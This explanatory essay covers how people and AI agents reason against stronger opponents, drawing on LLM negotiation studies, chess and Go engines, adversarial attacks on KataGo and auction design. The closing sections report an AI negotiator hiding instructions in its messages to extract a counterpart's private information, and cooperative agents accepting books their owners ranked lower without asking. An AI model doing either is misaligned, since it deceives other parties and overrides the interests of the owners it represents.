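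Liang and Xu found a very large effect from instructions that told both agents how quickly a deal would lose value for each of them. In the experiment, a seller who can make a product for $30 a unit negotiates with a buyer who resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A deal that comes one round later is worth 90 percent as much to an agent with a patience of 0.9, but only 40 percent as much to one with a patience of 0.4.

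When GPT-5.2 negotiated with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67 percent of the surplus if it was the more patient side and about 26 percent if the seller was. In negotiations between identical models, stated patience accounted for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experimental conditions could explain, but only about 14 percent of the total variation. Owners can choose how patient their agents are, so a company in a hurry could still tell its agent to act patiently. However, the other side in the experiment knew and believed the stated patience, and a real opponent might not.

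### When the more capable model gets less

Within one family of models, Liang and Xu's results agree with those of Project Deal. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5-mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

GPT-5.2 gets more than GPT-5-mini as both a buyer and a seller, whichever model is on the other side. A company would therefore have gained by upgrading its agent from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2.

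The pattern breaks down when the models come from different companies. This table again shows the buyer's share, now for the most capable model that Liang and Xu tested from each of three companies. The figure for Qwen3-Max buying from GPT-5.2 follows from averages they report:

| | Gemini 3 Pro buys | GPT-5.2 buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 53.9% | 43.0% | 61.2% |
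| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 54.3% | 37.9% | 59.1% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 79.0% | 66.4% | 91.4% |

As a buyer, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got more than GPT-5.2 did from each of the three sellers. As a seller, it gave every buyer most of the surplus. Two Qwen3-Max agents together achieved 98.7 percent of the largest possible surplus, so its poor results as a seller did not come from a general inability to find good deals. A company could therefore do badly if it chose a model to sell its products based on the model's overall ability or how well it buys.

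### Depth of reasoning or something simpler

None of these experiments measured how many steps ahead either side was thinking, so they don't show that the winners gained by deeper reasoning. Some of the weaker models lost because they miscalculated. In Liang and Xu's negotiations between identical models, one side went against its instructions and accepted a contract that lost it money in 36 percent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20 percent of Qwen2.5-14B's. Usually the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. The three most capable models never accepted a losing contract. Miscalculation can't explain much of the students' loss in the property sale, because a seller only has to compare the price with her own walk-away value.

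Persistence better explains that kind of negotiation. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, the talks lasted 0.43 rounds longer on average than when the roles were reversed, and the seller's profit was $931 instead of $680. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared people with four language models, found that people adapted to the situation and to what they inferred about the other side. The models made extreme offers and stuck to them however strong or weak their position was.

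A stubborn bargainer can profit without understanding the other side. Suppose Bob offers $310 for Ann's piano and raises his offer by $10 a round, while Ann asks $490 and comes down by $30 a round. They meet at $355, which gives Ann only $55 of the $200 surplus. Bob didn't need to know her walk-away value or predict her next offer. If Ann had conceded as slowly as Bob did, and neither had lost patience first, they would have met at $400 and split the surplus equally.

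To test whether GPT-5 gained by reasoning further than the students, an experimenter could compare it with a simple program that makes the same opening offers and concedes at the same pace but ignores what the student says. If the program did just as well, GPT-5's advantage would not have come from modeling its opponent. Repeating the test with newer models would show whether the result holds as models improve.

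## Can a person predict an agent that reasons better than they do?

Someone about to bargain with GPT-5 may have no idea what it will offer next but still be fairly sure that it will get a good price. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had the same trouble predicting specific actions when he tried to write about a mind greater than a human one. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the editor John Campbell rejected the story with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as intelligent as such a character to know what it would do.

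Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that "our models must be discarded" once machines surpass human intelligence, and that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) made the narrower claim that people can't predict a better player's moves but can often predict the result.

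### Moves and results

Yudkowsky imagined the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky's only way to guess either player's next move was to look for the best move himself, so he would make the same guess for both. But he still predicted that Kasparov would win, because he believed Kasparov was the better player. A loss or a draw would have been evidence against that belief.

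If Ann knew what chess move Kasparov would play in every position, she could play those moves herself and do as well as he does. She doesn't do as well, so she must predict the wrong move in some positions. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) presents the same reasoning as a proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person.

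This rules out only perfect prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance. Yosha Chess' *Oracle* reports that about 39 percent of the moves in a set of amateur games were the ones the chess program Stockfish ranks first. An amateur who predicted that Stockfish would play the move she would choose herself would therefore be right about four times in ten in such positions. She would still lose, because a few wrong predictions at important moments are enough to lose a game.

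The argument also assumes that the two players have the same information and can carry out the same actions. A card player may fail to predict her opponent only because she can't see his hand, and a tennis player may know where a champion will serve and still be unable to return the ball.

A person can know the result of a game without knowing the moves. Suppose Ann plays Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, and before each of its moves she writes down a probability for each legal move. Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using Ann's probabilities. Ann makes the same forecast for both programs' next move but expects different results from the game. If she always gives a total of 10 percent to moves that would in fact lose, RandomBlue has only a 1.5 percent chance of getting through 40 moves without playing one.

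A move she thought very unlikely is probably a mistake if RandomBlue plays it, but if Deep Blue plays it, she has probably overlooked how good it is and should expect to lose sooner.

Chess players forecast results with Elo ratings, which summarize a player's past results in one number. A player rated d points below her opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, started from a rating of about 1100 and worked out a chance of 1 in 24,000 against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen (2853) and 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish 14 (about 3549). Nobody needs to understand chess to make this forecast.

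Predicting the outcome requires knowing what the other agent wants. Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive even though he can't predict any of the turns. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss his flight, the friend's knowledge of the city would make arriving on time less likely.

This kind of prediction also works for systems that are less intelligent than the person predicting them. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, a person who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on. The prediction requires only that the system acts to reach a known target and has the means to reach it.

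A forecast of the result can help Ann decide whether to play, but not how to play. In a guessing game with several players, she may be confident that a clever opponent will usually beat her and still not know whether to guess 14 or 24. A player faces the same difficulty when her opponent reasons beyond her cognitive bound.

### When a better player is easier to predict

More rational opponents are sometimes easier to predict. In the dominance game from the Magic Mirror experiment, column A is best for Bob whatever Ann does. A perfectly rational Bob therefore always picks A, while a Bob who chooses at random picks it a third of the time. According to Arbital, superhuman play is impossible in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best move.

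Ann still has to know that her opponent is rational in the game they are playing. In two-player guessing games, GPT-4o reasoned further on average than students did but never chose zero, the one number that can't lose. Someone who expected it to find this dominant strategy because it was generally capable would have been wrong.

A person who knows a capable opponent's goals can also rule out some of what it might do. A buyer who can get a similar piano elsewhere for $500 won't pay $510 for Ann's unless he miscalculates. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the less capable models sometimes agreed to contracts that lost them money, while the three most capable never did, so predicting that a negotiator would refuse a losing deal worked best for the strongest models. But this prediction gives Ann only an upper limit, and she still doesn't know whether the buyer will stop at $350 or $450.

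Yampolskiy quotes similar replies to Vinge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if several independent superintelligences compete, economic rationality should make some of their behavior predictable. He also thought people could predict a good deal from the values of whoever builds the first one. Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics rule out some futures. These replies undermine Vinge's claim that people would have to discard all their models. They don't conflict with Yudkowsky's claim, because they concern broad patterns and limits, not particular moves.

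A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked why someone couldn't predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its calculations on paper. In principle, a person could. But *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Naphth, 2025) describes a setup in which the chess program Leela examines 20,000 positions before each move. At one position a minute, a person would need about two weeks without a break to predict a single move. A copy of the program would be much faster, but anyone with a copy can also play its moves, so the person and the copy together are as strong as the opponent.

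Some choices are random, so even a more intelligent opponent can't predict them. In the equilibrium of Crawford's invasion game, the Allies attack Calais with a probability of 40 percent. A German commander much cleverer than the Allies could work out that probability but not where the troops will land.

### Understanding a move afterwards

People can often understand a move they could not have found. In one game against Stockfish, titotal spotted a trap, moved a rook to avoid it and lost the rook to a different attack. Afterwards, titotal could explain why the move had failed and which square would have been safe.

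Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested how much grandmasters could learn from moves like these. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, used in its play. Four grandmasters tried to find its move in difficult positions that illustrated these ideas, then studied the continuations it had calculated, then tried new positions:

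| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero before | Matched AlphaZero after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four predicted AlphaZero's moves better after the lesson, although the sample is small and some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Even after the lesson, three of them missed AlphaZero's move more than half of the time.

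Yampolskiy cites a more pessimistic possibility, in which an agent wins with options that people "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". Chess is a poor test of this because the rules are fixed and everyone can see whether a move led to checkmate. In a field with unknown rules, such as human psychology, people might not know why a strategy worked even after it succeeded.

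### When the result is hard to predict

Forecasting the winner is easy when the players differ only in skill, but harder when the weaker player has some other advantage. In chess, the stronger player can give odds by starting without some pieces. Playing against the engine Stockfish 14, titotal won nine games out of ten when it started without its queen, about half when it started without two bishops, and about 2 percent when it started without a rook. He concluded that enough resources can outweigh almost any difference in intelligence, and that people who expect a superintelligent AI to win any conflict overlook this.

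Experts have also misjudged how much an advantage is worth. In 2025, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, lost a match of fast games 14–2 to a version of Leela that played without a knight. He then lost 9.5–4.5 to a version that played without a rook. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that this surprised Nakamura, who had expected the larger handicap to matter more. He misjudged its effect even though he knew the program's goal and had just seen how well it played.

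People do better against Leela in slow games, but even then an extra rook is often not enough. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), 17 strong players with an average rating of 2166 played Leela, which started without a rook. Players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move. Leela won 18 of the 31 games, drew eight and lost five, although the organizers write that for decades it had seemed obvious that a master would win with such an advantage. Everyone who beat Leela played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

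Outside chess, luck and missing information make results even harder to predict. A commenter on the LessWrong version of titotal's essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argues that under great uncertainty, an advantage in intelligence may show only "on average over a very long time". A much smarter forecaster would struggle to beat anyone at predicting the weather a year from now. If so, people should be less confident that a smarter agent will win a single real-world contest than that Stockfish will win a chess game.

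A strong player can also have a weakness that doesn't show in its record. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their programs won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, mainly by leading it into a kind of position it misjudged. The same programs lost to human amateurs. Human experts learned to use the same method against KataGo without a computer's help.

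A single rating can't describe these results, because KataGo beats the amateurs, the amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. Anyone who used KataGo's record against professionals to predict the winner between it and the attacking program would have been wrong. The attack also shows why it matters that the argument concerns *every* move. A human expert who uses the trick can win by predicting one blunder, even though she can't predict most of what KataGo will do.

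Programmers have since made the attacks harder but have not eliminated them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training KataGo on positions from the attack, training it through nine rounds of new attacks and defenses, and building a program on a different type of neural network. Some defenses stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three. After the nine rounds, a new attacker won 81 percent of games against the defended program at one superhuman setting, although training the attacker took less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train that program.

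In 2025, Ju and colleagues reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that another network design reduced an attacker's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. People therefore can't count on a weakness lasting, or assume that a strong program has no weaknesses.

### Three ways to be a better strategist

An opponent can outplay someone by taking more steps of mutual reasoning, by having a better model of how people behave, or by having better search or information. These advantages lead to different mistakes on the other side:

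| Opponent's advantage | Example | What the other player misjudges |
|---|---|---|
| More steps of mutual reasoning | Requests 17 in the 11–20 game because she expects a request for 18 | How far the opponent has thought |
| Better model of people | Learns from data which option a person tends to choose next | How predictable she is herself |
| Better search or information | Finds a winning attack many moves ahead, or knows a rival's costs | What her own options will lead to |

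The advantages often occur together. Leela's strength comes largely from search, but the version that plays without a knight also uses a network trained for such games. According to Naphth, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman chose that version's opening moves partly by how well they had worked against people.

Being good at search doesn't make a program good at predicting people. According to Yosha Chess, Maia, a program trained to imitate amateurs, correctly predicts about 52 percent of their moves, while assuming they will play Stockfish's best move is right only 39 percent of the time. Unlike level-1 players, who underestimate their opponents, Leela's odds versions overestimate theirs. According to the Leela Chess Zero project, they treat the other player as strong enough to score 50 percent despite the handicap, so they often allow an early draw against people they could have beaten.

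Level-k experiments measure only the number of steps of mutual reasoning. In a guessing game, everyone knows the rules and can easily calculate the payoffs, so search gives little advantage. Players usually choose only once or never see the results, so they can't learn an opponent's habits. The players are also fairly similar. Most are students facing other students, and even the economics PhD students in some experiments were only a few years ahead in the same education system.

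The experiments therefore explain little about why people lose to a chess program. When Stockfish's best reply surprises Ann, it is because she didn't see the move, not because she assumed Stockfish would miss it. A player who sees that every possible reply is harmless can play well without judging how intelligent her opponent is.

Even when an AI's advantage does consist of more steps, correcting people's beliefs about how many steps it takes may not help them much. Suppose Ann can take three steps of reasoning and believes that a model takes one, so she plays at level 2. In fact, the model takes eight. If she learns this, she will want to play at level 9, but she can only reach level 3. In the 11–20 game, she would then request 17 instead of 18, while the model requests 12. She would miss the bonus either way and earn one less than before.

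Ann's original belief was wrong by seven steps, but the error did her no harm. A correct belief would be more useful before the game, when she can still decide whether to play and how much to risk.

### Will people misjudge AI more than they misjudge one another?

People have less basis for guessing how an AI system thinks than how another person does. A student can guess what her classmates will find obvious because she probably finds it obvious too. That method may fail with a neural network, even one that plays a familiar game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays chess at grandmaster level in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. Its early layers represented human ideas, such as control of the center, with up to 85 percent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50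 and 65 percent.

People can also overestimate an agent that reasons better than they do. Someone who judges KataGo by human standards will underestimate its normal play but overestimate it in the positions where it blunders, since a person who played that well wouldn't make the same mistake.

Experience with AI also goes out of date quickly, because AI can improve more in a few years than a human opponent usually does. An amateur who had beaten Stockfish 14 nine times out of ten with an extra queen could not count on doing the same against every chess program. By December 2025, according to the Leela Chess Zero project, a person needed to be almost as strong as an International Master, the rank just below grandmaster, to break even in fast games against the version of Leela that plays without a queen. The shorter time limit explains part of the difference, but that version was also built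 to play at a disadvantage.

An AI system can also learn about people faster than they learn about it. By December 2025, Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games, far more than any of their opponents could have. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built learned from other people's choices how to steer participants toward one option, and the participants had no comparable data about it. In level-k experiments, by contrast, neither player has studied the other.

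There are also reasons to expect a smaller error with AI. People don't start by assuming that a machine reasons no further than they do. Barak and Costa-Gomes's students guessed lower against ChatGPT and Claude than against one another, although those models turned out to be weak players. Many participants in the Magic Mirror experiment seemed to recognize that they couldn't predict even a fellow student, so they probably wouldn't be confident of predicting a machine.

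People can also learn from stronger programs, as the four grandmasters did. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for signs of such learning in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another by adding stones at random points and recording which areas changed hands together in KataGo's predictions. Strongly linked positions are harder to play because one move can affect several fights at once.

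Professionals played such complex positions more often after AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a top player in 2016, and their games became more like those of strong programs. But in balanced positions, they made more errors as the fights accumulated, while the programs' error rates stayed low. AlphaGo can't be the only cause of the change, since it began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. The study doesn't test whether professionals became better at predicting a program's moves.

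Professionals had good conditions for learning because they trained with the programs regularly, the rules never changed, and each game had a clear winner. People are therefore more likely to correct a low opinion of AI in chess and Go than in bargaining, where they rarely learn what better deal they could have got. In bargaining, they may have only the impression that AI is clever, which isn't enough to decide whether to accept the next offer.

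## What protects the less sophisticated side?

A player who can't foresee a stronger opponent's moves can sometimes choose a strategy whose result doesn't depend on those moves. She may also find protection in the rules of the game, in signs that her opponent isn't behaving as she expected, or in an AI system that reasons on her behalf. None of these requires her to out-think the opponent, but each has drawbacks.

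### Play that no opponent can beat

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who rolls a die to pick each option a third of the time can expect to win a third of her games, lose a third and tie a third, whether her opponent is a child or a program that has studied millions of games. Even an opponent who knows she chooses this way can't expect to win more games than they lose.

Ann's equal mix also protects weak opponents from her. Suppose Bob plays rock half of the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. If Ann always played paper, she would win half of the games and lose a quarter. She would gain an average of 0.25 points per game, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, while the equal mix would average zero. But if Bob had favored rock only to lure her into playing paper, he could switch to scissors and win every game.

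Von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a strategy that guarantees at least its equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the other side does. In Crawford's invasion game, the Allies' equilibrium odds guarantee them an average of 0.2. The Allies can calculate these odds without knowing how German commanders think.

In other games, a safe choice may earn much less on average than a riskier one, or may not exist. In the 11–20 game, a player who takes the certain 20 gives up an average of 6 against the mixed group of opponents described earlier. In a guessing game with three or more players, no number guarantees even a share of the prize.

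### A limit fixed in advance

The closest equivalent in bargaining is a walk-away value that the negotiator works out beforehand and refuses to go below. If Ann rejects any price below the dealer's $300 for her piano, no buyer, however clever, can leave her worse off than if they had never met.

This limit does nothing to secure Ann a fair share. If Bob would pay up to $500, a price of $301 is above Ann's $300 limit but gives him $199 of the $200 surplus. The business students who sold a property to GPT-5 also had walk-away values, but on average they got less than half of the surplus.

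Ann could demand more than her walk-away value, at the risk of losing the sale. Suppose she thinks that Bob's limit is equally likely to be any amount from $300 to $600, and that he is so skilled that he always gets her down to the lowest price she will accept:

| Ann's lowest price | Chance of a deal | Her average gain over the dealer's offer |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 100% | $0 |
| $400 | 67% | $67 |
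| $450 | 50% | $75 |
| $500 | 33% | $67 |

Ann does best with a lowest price of $450, but half the time there is no deal, even though Bob would always have paid at least as much as the dealer. The failed deals waste an average of $37.50 in surplus. To choose her price, Ann needs a rough idea of what buyers will pay, but she doesn't need to predict Bob's tactics.

She also has to keep to her price. If she fixes it before the talks, Bob's skill at persuasion can't lower it, but neither can a good reason, such as a crack in the soundboard that she hadn't noticed. A $380 offer from a second dealer would help her more, because it would raise the amount she is sure of by $80 without making her turn down any deal worth taking.

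### Auctions with and without guesswork

Whoever sets the rules can remove the need to predict other people. In a sealed first-price auction, everyone submits a bid in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a painting is worth $100 to Ann. Her gain depends on the highest bid among her rivals:

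| Highest rival bid | First-price, Ann bids $50 | First-price, Ann bids $80 | Second-price, Ann bids $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $50 | $20 | $60 |
| $60 | $0 | $20 | $40 |
| $90 | $0 | $0 | $10 |
| $120 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the first-price auction, Ann wants to bid just above her strongest rival, so a bidder who predicts others well has an advantage. In the second-price auction, no bid would earn her more in any row than bidding her true value. A bid of $130 would win in the last row, but she would pay $120 for something worth $100 to her. Bidding her true value is therefore a dominant strategy, so she would gain nothing by learning what the others will bid.

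Switching from a first-price to a second-price auction needn't cost the seller anything. Suppose there are two bidders, each with a value drawn at random between $0 and $100. In equilibrium, each bids half her value in the first-price auction, and the winner pays $33.33 on average. In the second-price auction, the winner pays the other bidder's value, which also averages $33.33. But if inexperienced bidders bid too much in first-price auctions, the seller profits from their mistakes and has a reason to keep the first-price format.

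Second-price rules also require bidders to trust the auctioneer more. An auctioneer who has seen Ann's bid of $100 could invent a rival bid of $99 and charge her $99. In a first-price auction, she pays what she bid, so an invented lower bid wouldn't change her price.

### School places in Boston

Until 2005, Boston's public schools assigned students by a procedure that rewarded strategic families. Each family ranked the schools it wanted. In the first round, every school considered only the students who had ranked it first, and filled its places in a priority order set by the district. Schools with places left then considered the students who had ranked them second, and so on. A student who missed her first choice could therefore lose her second choice to someone with lower priority who had ranked that school first.

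A parents' group with about 180 members met regularly to discuss how to rank schools. It advised members to put a less popular school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. Other families were less careful. Nearly 20 percent of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top choices, and 27 percent of them got none of the schools they had listed.

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, modeled a city with two kinds of families. Sincere families list schools in their true order of preference, and sophisticated families choose the best response to everyone else's lists. Their smallest example has three schools with one place each, which we can call Adams, Baker and Clark, and three students:

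| Student | True preferences | Old procedure | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya (sophisticated) | Baker, Adams, Clark | Adams | Adams |
| Leo (sophisticated) | Baker, Clark, Adams | Baker | Clark |
| Sam (sincere) | Adams, Baker, Clark | Clark | Baker |

Sam has the highest priority at Baker and the lowest at Adams. Maya knows that Leo has priority over her at Baker, so she ranks Adams first and gets in ahead of Sam. Baker has given its place to Leo by the time it considers Sam, so Sam ends up at Clark, his last choice. He would have got into Baker if he had ranked it first.

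Under the replacement, schools accept students only provisionally. A rejected student applies to the next school on her list, which must take her if she has higher priority than someone it is holding a place for. When Adams turns Sam away, he applies to Baker and displaces Leo. Listing schools in their true order is now a dominant strategy for every student.

Pathak and Sönmez prove that, in equilibrium, the old procedure works as if sophisticated students had priority over sincere students at every school the sincere students did not rank first. Every sophisticated student does at least as well in the best equilibrium of the old procedure as under the replacement. This may explain why the leader of the parents' group told a public hearing, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources". The school committee voted for the change in July 2005.

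The losses to sincere families are less certain when many students share the same priority at a school. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large markets of this kind, many sincere students may prefer the old procedure, while many sophisticated students may prefer the new one. Some groups may even benefit from being sincere, as long as others know they are.

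### Making the best strategy obvious

A dominant strategy protects only people who use it. When Georganas and colleagues had students play a guessing game with a dominant strategy, very few chose it. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Shengwu Li (2017) asked what makes such a strategy easy to recognize. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might first deviate from it, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

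Bidding $100 in the sealed second-price auction fails this test. At worst, Ann wins nothing. If she bids $110 instead, at best nobody else bids and she gets the painting for free, a gain of $100. To see that $110 is never better, she has to compare the two bids separately for each bid her rivals might make.

A clock auction with the same prediction passes the test. The price rises steadily, and bidders drop out until one remains. Suppose Ann values the item at $100. At $80, she gets nothing if she leaves and can't lose money if she stays until $100. Beyond $100, she can only lose by staying, so she can decide at every price without thinking about what anyone else will do.

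Li compared such pairs of rules in the laboratory. In one pair, groups of four divided prizes of different cash values in an order of priority. Under one rule, everyone submitted a ranked list of the prizes, and under the other, the players took turns choosing. Nobody could gain by ranking a smaller prize above a larger one, yet 36 percent of the games with lists ended differently than they would have if everyone had played the dominant strategy. When players took turns, only 7 percent did. Participants also came closer to the dominant strategy in clock auctions than in sealed second-price auctions.

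Rules that make honesty the obvious best choice aren't always available. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) proved in *Stable Matching Mechanisms Are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* that the kind of procedure Boston adopted can't, in general, pass Li's test. Parents in Boston have to trust advice that honesty is best, or work through an argument they may not follow.

Some economists instead design rules for people who misjudge one another in the way level-k models describe. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2021), Crawford considered a buyer and a seller whose levels the designer can't observe. If the rules must give both a reason to report their values truthfully, the best choice is usually a posted price, which each side accepts or refuses. A posted price of $400 would let Ann and Bob trade and split their surplus equally. But if Ann's walk-away value were $420, they would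 miss a deal worth $80.

Designing for level-k players may not give the designer much more freedom. In *Level-k Mechanism Design*, De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2019) found that rules for such players must meet nearly the same conditions as rules for players in equilibrium. In *Mechanism Design with Level-k Types*, Kneeland (2022) applied the approach to trade between a buyer and a seller.

### Noticing that something is wrong

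Ann usually can't choose the rules, but in a long encounter she can check whether her opponent behaves as she expected. The artificial agents described earlier do this with an added mechanism for detecting anomalies. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) measured how much it helps them.

The main test was a 12-round game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of one unit of money. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver believes it faces one of three simple senders. One makes random offers. The other two try to keep as much as they can, but raise their offers after a refusal until they reach a limit. The receiver therefore gains by refusing low offers from these two, but not from the random sender.

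A deeper sender can exploit this reasoning. It opens with a generous offer, which convinces the receiver that the offers are random, and then makes much lower offers. The receiver keeps accepting because it sees no way to influence a random sender. The deeper sender keeps 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expects.

With the added mechanism, the receiver runs two checks for each kind of sender on its list. The first is whether the sequence of offers looks typical of that kind of sender, judged partly by how much a file-compression program can shrink it, since repetitive offers shrink more than random ones. The second is whether the receiver's total earnings are within the range it would expect. If no kind of sender passes both checks, the receiver refuses every further offer.

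Refusing also hurts the receiver, but the threat of refusal restrains a sender that can foresee it. In the simulations, the deeper-reasoning sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and give away more. Its earnings relative to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

In the journal version, *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2026), the outcome depends on the sender and on how strict the checks are. The best settings for the checks raised the receiver's average earnings from 0.1 to 0.2 per round against a deeper-reasoning sender that accepted a small profit. A sender that would accept no less than half usually set off the alarm early, and both sides then earned very little.

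The alarm also goes off when nobody is cheating. Against a sender whose offers really were random, the receiver should have earned about 0.5 per round, but it earned only about 0.4 even with the loosest settings. Stricter settings could destroy the relationship. If one setting both gained 0.1 against the deceiver and lost only 0.1 against the honest sender, the mechanism would raise the receiver's average earnings only if more than half of senders were deceivers.

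The alarm can also make a player switch to the strategy with the best worst-case result. In a second game, where one side's gain was the other's loss, a player tried to mislead an opponent who saw through the trick and took 2 points from it in each round. With the added mechanism, the player detected that its predictions were failing and switched to that strategy, after which both sides earned zero.

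People would find these checks harder. The simulated receiver could calculate what to expect because it knew exactly how each simple sender behaves, but someone selling a house for the first time can't tell an unusual offer from an ordinary one. In an interview with AIhub, one of the researchers also warned that thinking hard about other minds, though helpful in a hostile environment, leads to paranoia in a friendly one.

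### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

Ann could also get help from an AI system that reasons as well as her opponent. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of providing this help. The 243 participants played Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game in groups of three. Each group played three games with a different kind of help in each, and players could decide at every turn whether to use it.

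The adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept or change. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate moved for the player, who couldn't veto its choice. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Groups of these agents achieved 59.5 percent of the largest possible gains when they traded with one another, while groups of people without help had achieved 53.7 percent in the earlier experiment.

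| | Adviser | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in group gains compared with no AI (percentage points) | +0.6 | +2.6 | +8.4 |
| p-value, corrected for three comparisons | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Share of proposals made with the AI | 55% | 43% | 49% |
| Participants who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

The remaining 21 percent of participants wanted no AI. Only the delegate produced a sizable gain, but most participants preferred another option. Many of those who chose the adviser said they liked to stay in control.

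The evidence for the gain is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the gain as significant, but it is significant only before the correction (p = 0.033). The groups without AI also came from the earlier experiment, so AI help was not randomly assigned.

Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference between the three to a "human filter". When the adviser suggested a proposal, players changed it 29 percent of the time, more often to a smaller trade than to a larger one. Only 30.5 percent changed their own proposal after hearing from the coach, and players almost never changed their minds about whether to accept an offer.

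This can't be the whole explanation. Trades that began with the adviser's help created nearly as much value as those the delegate proposed, and the two kinds were almost equally common. The larger difference was in the proposals people made by themselves, which created more value in games with a delegate. Good proposals from the delegate may have improved everyone's trading, or the better traders may have chosen to play without it. Time pressure could also have held back the adviser and the coach, since players had 60 seconds for each proposal and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond.

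The AI delegates did not seem to benefit their users at other players' expense. In games with a delegate, players who never used it for proposals earned an average of 21.8 percent of the largest possible group gains, compared with 20.1 percent for those who did and 17.9 percent for players in groups without AI. But everyone in a group had access to the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to someone whose opponent has a better model.

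### Loyalty, suspicion and unequal agents

When both sides send an agent, someone has to decide how hard the agents should bargain and how far they should trust each other. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was working on this problem. According to a summary of the report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), two people familiar with the company's thinking said it had asked law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still reaching a fair result. Anthropic declined to comment. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the question as how a machine can be loyal to its client without overriding the other side's interests.

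The company is reportedly studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another, including how often an agent should check with its owner. It wants agents to be skeptical of their counterparts without becoming too suspicious, as Alon and colleagues' receiver did with honest senders. It has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

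Agents' loyalty to their owners was already a problem in Anthropic's book-trading experiment. Agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could get one for its owner. An owner might approve of that but might also want to be asked first.

Suspicion is sometimes justified. In one of the negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran between AI agents, an agent hid instructions in its messages to try to trick its counterpart into revealing private information. If Bob's agent reveals his $500 limit, Ann's agent can ask for $499. Even if Bob's agent keeps the limit secret, it may overspend, as the iPhone buyer's agent did. A payment system that refuses to transfer more than $500 would be safer than an instruction to the agent.

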